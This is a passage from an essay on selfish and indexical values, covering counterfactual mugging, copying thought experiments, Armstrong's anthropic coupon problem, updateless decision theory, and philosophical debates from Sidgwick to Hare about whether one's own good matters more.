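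Whether paying is a good policy also depends on which predictor one expects to meet. Readers invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about a third. A defender of UDT can answer that Nesov's problem contains only Omega, but a real agent that chose its policy before observing anything would have to guess how common each kind of predictor was.

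Another weakness of the mugging as a test of self-regard is that even an unselfish person can have reason to refuse. Suppose Ann is completely unselfish and would give all the money to famine relief. If she goes by what she has observed, she should still refuse, because the $100 can feed somebody and the $10,000 doesn't exist. Her refusal comes from how she uses evidence. Testing whether selfishness causes trouble of its own requires a case in which an unselfish agent would have none.

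### One unit for oneself or two for one's copy

Wei Dai gave such a case in a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, after a reader doubted that the mugging had a right answer. Somebody is about to copy Ann. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Ann cares only about her own pleasure and thinks she is equally likely to find herself as either copy.

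| Option | Value to Ann beforehand | Value to the copy that chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for the chooser | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 units for the other copy | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 |

Ann hopes that the chooser will give the 2 units away, but the chooser will keep its 1 unit. If she can alter her values before the copying, then by her own standards she should give up her current form of selfishness and start caring about both copies. An unselfish Ann would face no conflict, because to her giving is worth 2 and keeping is worth 1, both before and after the copying.

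The copies conflict because both inherit Ann's pointer to herself, which now refers to a different individual in each. The narrowing agent's copies come into the same conflict slightly later. Just after the copying, both have made all of Ann's observations, so each still cares about the other. They stop caring about each other when one of them learns that it is the chooser.

Partial self-regard may avoid the conflict. If the chooser gives the other copy's pleasure a weight of w, it will give the 2 units away when 2w is more than 1, which means w must be above 0.5. The weight of about 0.39 calculated from Engel's dictators is too low, but that is a rough figure for strangers. People might feel closer to a copy of themselves, or they might resent it as a rival for their house and family.

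If both copies had the same choice and were certain to decide alike, even a completely selfish copy should give, because it would then receive 2 units instead of 1. If only one copy can choose, the other cannot give anything in return. A chooser who still sees a reason to give, because the other copy would have been just as generous in its place, has accepted the reasoning behind paying Omega.

Participants in these discussions looked for other ways Ann could stay selfish. One pointed out that copies with conflicting values might still cooperate if they could strike a bargain. If the payoffs were in pounds, the other copy could promise to hand back £1.50 of its £2, leaving both better off than if the chooser had kept £1. But the payoffs are in pleasure, which a copy can't hand back. Another suggested that a selfish agent might want its future selves to be free to follow *their* selfish preferences,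 as some parents want their children to make their own choices. Such an Ann would not mind the chooser's decision, though she would have to value her copies' freedom more than their pleasure.

A later proposal was to give priority to the original. If Ann's body survives and the machine builds a duplicate beside it, both copies would serve the one with the old body. The duplicate would give the 2 units away and the original would keep its 1 unit, as Ann would have wanted beforehand. But the duplicate would remember Ann's whole life and feel its own headaches, yet care only about the original's. The proposal also needs another rule for cases where the machine destroys the old body and builds two new ones. The one suggested was to give priority to whichever successor the original would have named.

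### What a selfish person should pay for a coupon

Ann exists before the copying and can form a view about it, but the people in a problem devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom have no past. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two, each in a separate but identical room. Nobody can tell how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and must decide how much to offer for it. We call the price x and assume that each extra pound is worth as much as the last.

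The answer is straightforward for people who care about everyone. If they want the total amount of money in human hands to be as large as possible, the purchase is worth

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

because two people gain on tails and only one loses on heads. They should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If they care about the average amount per person, the 2 disappears, the value is 0.5 − x, and they should pay no more than 50p.

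Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argued that selfish people should behave like those who care about the average. Beluga, a LessWrong user, disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014). Beluga imagined that each of two rooms already contains a gnome that will adopt the goals of any human who appears there. The gnome doesn't know which room it is in, but a human is certain to appear beside it if the coin lands tails and has an even chance of appearing if it lands heads. A gnome that sees a human should therefore think tails twice as likely as heads, and advise the human to pay up to two thirds of a pound. The human seems to have no reason to ignore this advice, since the gnome shares the human's goals and knows as much about the coin.

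Armstrong accepted the argument, restated it without the gnomes, and then found a rival to it. Call the two people who might exist Jack and Roger. Jack, who is selfish, doesn't care what happens in a world without him. There is a probability of 0.5 that the coin lands tails and both exist, 0.25 that it lands heads and only Jack exists, and 0.25 that it lands heads and only Roger exists. To Jack, a policy of buying is worth

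0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

which is positive as long as x is below two thirds.

But Jack and Roger are exactly alike, and their names are only labels. Jack might reason that a world containing one perfect replica of him is no different from a world containing him. He would then care about the replica's losses as if they were his own. Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, had proposed that a person survives as whoever is their "closest continuer", meaning roughly the individual most like them and most closely connected with them. If Jack cares about his closest counterpart in each world, then on heads somebody he cares about always loses x, and the purchase is worth

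0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

so he should pay no more than 50p. At a price of 60p, the first Jack expects to gain 5p and buys, while the second expects to lose 10p and refuses.

Nobody could tell these two kinds of selfishness apart in ordinary life, because neither Jack is ever offered a world with a replica in his place. Both save for their old age and take the last biscuit. They would differ if someone invented a teleporter that scanned a traveller, built a copy at the destination and destroyed the original. The second Jack would willingly step in, but the first might not. Armstrong concluded that "selfish" is only part of a definition, like "featherless biped", and that arguing about which Jack was really selfish was pointless. He thought that theories of personal identity have the same status, since each can serve as a rule about whom to care for. On one such theory, a person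 who divides in two no longer exists. Someone who cared only about survivors as that theory defines them would have no preference between the two options in Wei Dai's copying problem.

### Objections to the two prices

Armstrong's readers pressed him hardest on what happens when several individuals have an equal claim to be "me". A user called lackofcheese considered a selfish person who averages over everyone he might be, given what he knows. Before he learns his name, he will pay at most 50p for the coupon. If he learns that he is Jack, the remaining possibilities are tails, which originally had a probability of 0.5, and heads with Jack, which had 0.25, so he will pay up to two thirds of a pound. The same holds if he learns that he is Roger. He already knows that he is one of the two, so he is certain to want the coupon at 55p once he learns which, yet he turns it down at that price beforehand.

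Armstrong replied that this person doesn't have a proper utility function over worlds. While the person is ignorant of his name, he gives full value to "either Jack alone or Roger alone", but once he learns it, he counts only half of that prospect. If he counted it at half from the start, he would offer two thirds throughout. The objection therefore rules out only one way of reaching 50p, as lackofcheese agreed. Someone who cares about his closest counterpart can consistently stay at 50p, because he cares about Roger in the world that contains only Roger, whatever his own name turns out to be.

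Another example shows how odd it is to average over people in the same state of knowledge. A researcher brings in a hundred people, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" would normally pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Averaging gives a top price of only 50 cents. If the ticket costs x dollars, the average person who hears "heads" gains 1 − x if the coin landed heads and loses x if it landed tails, and the coin is equally likely to land either way. Caring about one's closest counterpart doesn't have this result, because all hundred people exist however the coin lands and each can simply care about himself.

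Another objection was that Armstrong had given up too soon on finding a right answer. Early humans might agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, but argue about whether a penguin is one. Their agreement about the familiar cases doesn't settle that question, but it may still have a right answer. Similarly, a theory of what people are might show that one Jack has misunderstood who he is. Until someone produces that theory, Armstrong's position has the advantage of explaining why each Jack finds his own calculation obvious.

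Other readers thought that values were irrelevant and that a selfish person should pay the probability of tails. But this probability is disputed too. If the machine runs a hundred times, it will produce about 50 people on heads and 100 on tails, so about two thirds of the people will have tails, even though only about half the tosses land tails. Armstrong argues that the usual ways of fixing a probability don't settle whether to count people or tosses. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, reaches a similar view about all beliefs that concern only which individual one is. She argues that, for practical purposes, the probabilities people give to such beliefs just encode their goals, and that no particular probabilities are ever rationally required. If so, Jack can't first find the probability and then use it to work out what he should pay if he is selfish.

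Armstrong thinks evolution explains why people feel sure that there is a fact about who counts as "me". A gene does better if its carrier looks after the body that will carry it tomorrow, and until now each body has had only one continuation. Selection therefore didn't prepare people for duplication, and an inborn pointer could have worked perfectly throughout human history without determining who it would pick out in a case like Jack's.

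### Whether selfish agents should have committed themselves

In 2023, Wei Dai listed selfishness among the problems UDT had left unsolved. He wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the difficulty only by assuming that agents have no such values, although people seem to have them. A UDT agent doesn't have to care about its copies equally. It could favour the copy on the left, but then both copies would favour that one. It can't favour whichever copy it turns out to be, as a selfish human presumably would.

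Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replied that this might describe people accurately without being a reason to think they are rational. She thinks it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. She compared the disagreement between copies to that between a person's present and future selves when they discount time inconsistently. Suppose someone divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1D, where D is the number of days until it arrives. Today, $50 in 30 days is worth $12.50 to him and $60 in 35 days is worth $13.33, so he plans to wait for the $60. On day 30, the $50 is worth $50 and the $60 only $40, so he takes the $50. If he foresees this, he should arrange today to receive the $60 on day 35. Kosoy thinks a rational agent would settle both kinds of disagreement by a sort of internal negotiation.

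The comparison works well for Ann before the copying, when she could still bind both copies and would gain by it, but less well for the chooser afterwards. The man who waits until day 35 gets $60 himself and will probably be glad of it, whereas the chooser who gives away 2 units never gets anything in return and has nothing to negotiate for.

Armstrong assumes that agents can commit themselves to a future decision unless the future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Ann's copies will remember her decision, but if they are selfish, the one who chooses will have different preferences from hers. She would have to change those preferences or arrange a penalty, because a resolution alone would not bind someone who no longer shared her reasons for making it.

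Most people have made no such arrangement. In a discussion of a related puzzle, one participant imagined a selfish person who concedes that it would have been better to commit himself earlier. But he never did, he says, and given his values, acting selfishly is now rational. The participant saw no way to answer him without showing that his values were wrong. Someone else suggested that such a person could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counted only people in his position. But he would then be selfish in a new and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before agreeing. He also couldn't make the change permanent, since people can't rewrite their values as a machine might.

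As Beluga noted, it makes no sense to ask what price the people in Bostrom's rooms should have committed to, because whether they would exist depended on the coin. They therefore can't be blamed for not committing to one. A newborn is in much the same position. UDT evaluates policies from a standpoint before all observation. No human being has ever occupied that standpoint, so no one has broken a promise made there.

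Reflective consistency also doesn't show that an agent's values are good. Armstrong describes someone who regards himself as a different person at each moment and cares nothing for his later selves. He might step off a cliff because he believes someone else will hit the ground. The fall would kill him, but by his own standards he has no reason to change his values, because he doesn't care what values his later selves have.

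Researchers are still working out which agents would keep their own design. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Someone building a machine could use such results to learn which designs will last. The results are less relevant to human selfishness, because a person whose values would not survive self-modification may never get the chance to modify them.

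Wei Dai's view has changed only a little. In March 2024, he commented on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay about whether agents should revise their beliefs on the evidence of their own existence. He allowed that doing so might be correct for people with indexical values, but said he was in essentially the same position as in 2011 on whether it is right to have such values.

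## Whether explaining self-concern justifies or undermines it

Wei Dai wrote *Where do selfish values come from?* partly because he wanted to know what to do about such values. He pointed out that people, unlike a narrowing agent, needn't give themselves a fixed self-description, because they judge themselves by something harder to define, which he called "normativity" or "philosophy". He saw three options for a selfish person: freezing his present values, restoring the values he had before observation changed them, or keeping an inconsistent way of deciding.

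### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

The narrowing agent would itself choose to freeze its values. Once Ann has read the number on her door and cares only about Ann, she has a selfish reason never to start caring about somebody else instead. But a miser has the same kind of reason to remain a miser. Freezing would also be rash for anyone young, because a man who froze his values at twenty would fix how much he cared about children he hadn't yet had.

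A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change whom he cares about, and try to undo the change. Wei Dai noted that anyone who restored the values he had before his first observation would no longer be selfish. In the example of the three rooms, Ann would go back to caring equally about herself, Ben and Carl.

This works only if people have the narrowing design, and the original version of that design narrows too quickly to describe them. AIXI values its own reward from its first cycle, so it has no impartial state to go back to. A person with an inborn pointer to their own body wouldn't have one either, because the pointer would be there from the start. If newborns are like Keramati and Gutkin's animals, their reward depends only on their own bodies. Rewinding an adult's values would then mostly remove what she had learned to value since birth, and might take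 away her love for her daughter while leaving her desire for food.

Even the narrowing agent may have no impartial values to recover. One of Wei Dai's commenters suggested that such an agent could have the same selfish goal throughout but not know at first what the goal requires, because it doesn't know which agent it will turn out to be. Suppose Ann, before she opens her eyes, thinks she is equally likely to be any of the three. She again has to choose between 4 units of welfare for each of them and 6 for Ann alone. Sharing would certainly bring her 4, while the other option has a one in three chance of bringing her 6, for an expected value of 2. After she sees the blue walls, she knows that she is Ann or Ben, and the expected values are 4 for sharing and 3 for the other option. After she reads her number, she knows that she is Ann and the values are 4 and 6, so she keeps everything.

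This Ann made the same choices as the narrowing agent at each stage, but her values never changed. She only found out who she was. Rewinding her would make her forget that fact, and it is hard to see why she should think that an improvement.

Letting experience change one's values is not always a mistake, either. A boy who sees someone beat a dog may begin to care about dogs, and few people would want to reverse that. To justify rewinding his values, a person needs a reason to think that learning which person he is should not affect whom he cares about.

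Wei Dai also suggested that someone might keep an "irrational" way of deciding because he values having one that isn't too alien. This is hard to refute, but one could defend almost any familiar habit the same way. Wei Dai concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

### Sidgwick's two principles

Moral philosophers had been arguing for more than a century about whether it should matter which person one is. Two conflicting principles seemed self-evident to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher. One was rational egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself. The other was universal benevolence, the view that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from "the point of view of the universe". He called the conflict the dualism of practical reason, and he ended *The Methods of Ethics* in despair over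 it.

Suppose that after a shipwreck a man can save either himself, with thirty years left to live, or a stranger with thirty-five. He has an egoistic reason to save himself and a benevolent reason to save the stranger. According to *Conflicting reasons* (Parfit, 2016), Sidgwick believed that in such conflicts there is no truth about which reason is stronger. Parfit thought there are such truths, though they are imprecise. He held that in a case like this the man may save himself, because he has a strong reason to give himself many more years and only a weak moral reason to save the stranger, since that outcome would be only slightly better.

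Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, objected that this comparison is already made from the man's point of view, because it sets all thirty of his years against only the five extra years the stranger would live. An impartial comparison would set his thirty years against her thirty-five. However, they conceded Parfit's point that the man actually occupies this partial point of view.

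Sidgwick defended egoism by saying that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism explains why egoism needs a defence. If someone promotes the welfare of only blue-eyed people, we expect him to explain what is special about blue eyes. An egoist promotes the welfare of only one person, himself, and seems to owe a similar explanation.

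An egoist might answer that he simply prefers his own welfare, as he might prefer anchovies to broccoli. But a preference for blue-eyed people would not excuse favouring them. Sidgwick may have meant that each person has his own history and memories, and perhaps special access to his own mind, but believers in universal benevolence accept this without drawing an egoistic conclusion. Or he may have meant that one's own point of view is a natural place to stop. Then he had to explain why the points of view of one's family and country, which he thought arbitrary, are not natural stopping places too.

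A better reply is that explanations have to end somewhere. When a man says that he took a job because it would make him better off, nobody asks why that matters. If he gave a reason that appealed to blue eyes, people would still ask why they matter.

### Whether evolution discredits self-regard

Natural selection may be the only reason people stop asking at that point. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) used this suspicion to argue for impartiality.

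De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to Sharon Street, who had used evolution to argue against the idea that there are moral truths independent of what people value. *La réponse naturelle* (Aubé Beaudoin, 2015) summarises her argument as a dilemma in which believers in such truths must either deny or assert a connection between those truths and the pressures of selection. If they deny it, they have no reason to trust their moral beliefs. If they assert it, they make a claim about evolution that Street thought scientifically unacceptable. De Lazari-Radek and Singer denied the connection but argued that there is still reason to trust one moral belief.

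De Lazari-Radek and Singer assumed that an intuition loses its authority if the process behind it would have produced it whether or not it was true. Natural selection would have convinced people that their own interests have a special claim on them, whether or not they do, because ancestors who looked after themselves left more descendants. It is unlikely to have produced the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since people who act on that belief usually have fewer offspring. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concluded that people reach universal benevolence through reason, a general ability that selection favoured because it is useful for many other things. Of Sidgwick's two principles, only universal benevolence would then keep its authority.

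The conclusion about reason goes further than the evidence, because culture also spreads beliefs that genes would not, and these can be false. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, devotes a chapter to how belief in universal benevolence might have arisen in a way that discredits it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer pointed to thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who seem to have arrived at the same principle. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses their title, replies that these traditions mostly base their ethics on social roles or reciprocity and are far from universal benevolence. An egoist could also find plenty of support in them for reasonable self-love.

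Crisp's other objection was that selection wouldn't produce egoism either. Hamilton's rule implies that it should produce people who make sacrifices for their kin, whereas an egoist would make none for a cousin he hardly knew. Singer and de Lazari-Radek granted this but denied that egoism and benevolence are equally far from what selection favours. By saving his own life, a man keeps the chance to have children or help his relatives, which he would usually lose by dying for a stranger.

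This part of the dispute matters less for self-regard than for egoism. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, thinks de Lazari-Radek and Singer chose the wrong target. Rational egoism is the view that people have reason to promote *only* their own good, and evolution may well explain why most people reject this peculiar idea. Evolution best explains the ordinary belief that people have reason to give priority to themselves and their kin. Self-regard is part of that belief, so if the debunking argument works at all, it should work against self-regard.

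Crisp also pointed out that an evolutionary origin doesn't always discredit a belief. People's ability to do arithmetic evolved, yet nobody doubts for that reason that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that miscounting would have left an ancestor worse off, whereas true moral beliefs gave no comparable advantage over false ones. This is a fair answer, though they described their argument as persuasive but not decisive.

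### Kahane's reply about pain

Kahane's main objection is that the argument, if it works, also undermines beliefs that universal benevolence depends on. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of, so it gives no guidance without some belief such as "pain is bad". Natural selection can perhaps explain that belief more easily than any other belief about what matters. Kahane quotes Street's example of a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones, which would have poor prospects of reproducing.

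If an origin in natural selection discredits the belief that one's own pain matters more than a stranger's, it should equally discredit the belief that pain matters at all. Some beliefs about the good life might survive because selection would never have encouraged them, such as Kahane's examples of the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. But a utilitarianism that promoted these impartially and was indifferent to suffering would be very different from Peter Singer's.

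De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated the problem and replied that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, then none gains an advantage from escaping debunking, and people can go back to their other reasons for choosing between them. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is so great. If they found out that they admired him only because someone had brainwashed them, they should stop thinking he was great rather than continue the disagreement.

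They could also say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, so evolution happened to push people towards a truth. But someone who favours himself can say, as Sidgwick did, that reason confirms self-regard too. Or they could say that the belief that pain is bad is too firm to give up because of a theory about its origin, but many people are equally firm in thinking that they may put their own lives first. If they instead gave up the idea that moral truths are independent of human attitudes, an evolutionary origin would no longer threaten either the belief about pain or self-regard.

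A more promising reply is that people know from experience that pain is bad. A man with toothache learns this by attending to how the toothache feels, not by inferring it from a theory. He notices an unpleasant quality that somebody else's toothache could share. If that quality is what gives him a reason to stop his own pain, there is the same reason to stop the other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes arguments of this kind to Thomas Nagel and Stuart Rachels.

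Kahane replies that feeling a pain is different from perceiving that it is bad, and that evolution could explain why people move so readily from one to the other. It is also unclear what evolution would add if the escape succeeded, since the man could learn that pain is bad whoever has it without knowing anything about natural selection. Kahane says of a similar reply that anyone who could show by reflection alone that partiality is a mistake would not need an evolutionary argument against it.

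A successful debunking argument would show only that a strong feeling in favour of self-regard is poor evidence for it. This would not show that self-regard is mistaken, but defenders of self-regard would need another argument.

Crisp still thinks that egoism can resist evolutionary arguments about as well as benevolence can, but he has come to doubt self-interest for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants are prepared to throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are completely unselfish, giving no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. Crisp finds the first group more clearly irrational, and takes this to show that value is a more secure basis for judgement than identity.

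If the unselfish people in the example are making no mistake, then self-regard is optional, like a taste for music, but not necessarily irrational. Crisp adds that egoism requires a self that lasts through time, whereas the idea that more well-being is better than less would make sense even if there were only moments of consciousness. He makes these points tentatively, because he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement where equally competent colleagues disagree.

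### Whether "it is me" is a reason

Setiya (2015), in *Selfish Reasons*, gave a different argument against self-concern, based on what is involved in thinking of somebody as "me". He defines a reason of self-concern as one that ultimately appeals to one's own well-being and has force because that well-being is one's own. A surgeon who looks after her health so that she can keep operating is not acting on such a reason, because she does it for her patients' sake.

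*Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien, 2023) defends self-concern against him, starting with an example. Ten people take part in a drug trial in which one gets the drug and the rest get a placebo. The researchers discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. Each participant feels sorry for the unlucky person. If one of them learns that *she* is that person, she reacts quite differently, and the difference seems reasonable.

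Setiya accepts that people react like this but denies that "it is me" justifies the difference. As Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct his argument, it has two premises. The first is that people think of themselves as "I" because they know about themselves immediately, without inference or testimony, as when a woman knows without looking that her legs are crossed. The second is that the relation that lets someone think about a thing should also explain why such thoughts matter in practice. For example, thinking of a glass as "here" depends on the glass being nearby, which is why it makes sense to reach for it. But immediate knowledge of a person seems no reason to care more about her. If a woman could feel the position of a stranger's legs, she wouldn't owe him any special concern.

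Setiya still thinks self-regard is justified, but for a different reason. He thinks a person's humanity is enough to justify loving them, though it doesn't require anyone to, and that love normally involves disproportionate concern. A man may therefore love himself and put himself first, just as he may love his wife and put her first. He is justified in loving himself because he is human, as everybody is.

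Guillot and O'Brien object that this makes self-concern too optional. A trial participant who hated himself would still feel a particular dread on learning that he had taken the drug. They also find it odd that Setiya describes self-love as the original case of love at first sight, and ask how immediate knowledge of oneself can be a reason for love if it is no reason for concern. Setiya could answer that it isn't meant as a reason. People tend to love those they grow up with, and growing up together explains their love but isn't what justifies it. Similarly, living in one body from birth could explain why each person loves that human being.

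Their own defence starts from the premise about immediate knowledge, which they think is incomplete. A person has a special way of knowing about herself, but she is also the one she changes directly when she acts, since she can move a spoon only by moving her hand. Setiya had considered this and replied that it makes her valuable to herself only as a means of getting things done.

Guillot and O'Brien answer with the case of a woman who has one paralysed hand. She might pick it up with her good hand and use it as a tool to press the keys of a keyboard, but she doesn't use her good hand that way when she types with it. Similarly, when she considers whether to write a letter, she asks only whether to write it, not whether she herself would be the best instrument for writing it.

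They then argue that a person is the source of her aims as well as the one who carries them out. To value anything, she has to give some authority to her own judgement that it is valuable. An Olympic winner who had no faith in the judges could not sensibly treasure the medal. Similarly, they think that someone who cares about anything must also value herself as the one who cares.

Guillot and O'Brien acknowledge that philosophers dispute this step. The medal example suggests why, since the winner has to trust the judges' eyesight and fairness but need not care whether the judges have toothache. Likewise, a woman could respect her own judgement without thinking that her comfort matters. Guillot and O'Brien reply that if a creature is valuable in itself, its good is surely worth wanting for its own sake, and the good of creatures like us includes well-being.

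Another difficulty is that other people also make judgements and set themselves aims, so if this ability is what matters, it matters in everyone. Guillot and O'Brien accept that there is a reason to value it in everyone, but say that each person has a further reason to value her own. She can always question someone else's decision about what to do, whereas she acts from the standpoint of her own.

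Even if they are right, they have not justified self-regard, and they don't claim to. They hold that what happens to a person matters to her in a *different* way from what happens to others, not that it matters *more*. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who observed that a man who insures only his own house doesn't thereby prefer that his neighbour's burn. A woman could feel the special dread in the drug trial and still give her own legs no more weight than anyone else's. So Setiya's challenge to putting oneself first is still unanswered.

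### Hare's view that one's own experiences are present

The philosopher Caspar Hare defended the stronger claim, that one's own pain really can be worse. He did so in a 2007 article, *Self-Bias, Time-Bias, and the Metaphysics of Self and Time*, and in his book *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009).

Hare began from a conflict much like Sidgwick's. Most people would rather somebody else had a painful operation than have it themselves. This seems incompatible with two other things they may think, that they should prefer whichever outcome is better and that an outcome is no worse just because the patient is one person rather than another. Hare's solution was that the two outcomes really do differ. If Ann has the operation, the pain is *present* to her. Most people would add that if Ben has it, the pain is equally present to him. Hare proposed that Ann should drop the words "to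 her" and say that her pain is present and Ben's is not, even though he really does suffer it.

Hare called his view egocentric presentism, by analogy with presentism in the philosophy of time, the view that only the present is real. Somebody who had a tooth out on Tuesday may be glad on Wednesday that it's over. A complete list of events and their dates would be the same on both days, so her relief doesn't seem to be about anything on the list. A presentist says the pain was present and now isn't, and that this is a fact about the world. Hare thought a list of everyone's experiences leaves out a similar fact, namely which of them are present. If pain is worse when it is present, Ann can prefer the better outcome and still prefer that Ben have the operation.

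One objection is that Ben can claim, with as much certainty as Ann, that his pains are present and hers are not. If presence is a fact about the world and not merely a relation to somebody, they can't both be right, and there seems to be no reason to believe Ann over Ben.

Hare's answer relies on a comparison with time. People in 1900 said that 1900 was present, and a presentist today agrees that this was true then, without thinking that 1900 is present now. Similarly, Ann can agree that *from Ben's point of view* only Ben's experiences are present, and still hold that only hers are in fact present. On this account, Ben believes what anybody in his place should believe, so he isn't being foolish.

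The comparison also helps answer an objection based on the debunking argument. The objection is that Ann's way of forming the belief that her experiences are the present ones seems very unreliable, since it convinces eight billion other people of the same thing about theirs, and at most one of them can be right. But people at every moment in history have also believed that their own moment was the present one, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that this moment is the present one.

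Unlike the people of 1900, though, Ben can argue back. If Ann persuades him to accept Hare's theory, he will conclude that his own experiences are the present ones, which is the opposite of what she believes. So when she asks him to take the operation because her pain would be worse, she can't offer him a reason that he should accept.

Guillot and O'Brien explain the same analogy with fewer assumptions. They agree that "now" and "me" both seem to matter in a special way, but say this is because a person can act only now and only as herself. On their account, being me is not an additional good quality that one person has and everyone else lacks. If this limit on action is enough to explain why one's own pain seems so different, there is less reason to believe in Hare's extra fact.

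It is also not obvious why presence should make pain worse. The comparison with time helps only a little, because next week's toothache isn't present either, and most people still think it worth seeing a dentist to avoid it. If pain that isn't happening now can matter as much as pain that is, Hare needs another reason why someone else's pain should matter less.
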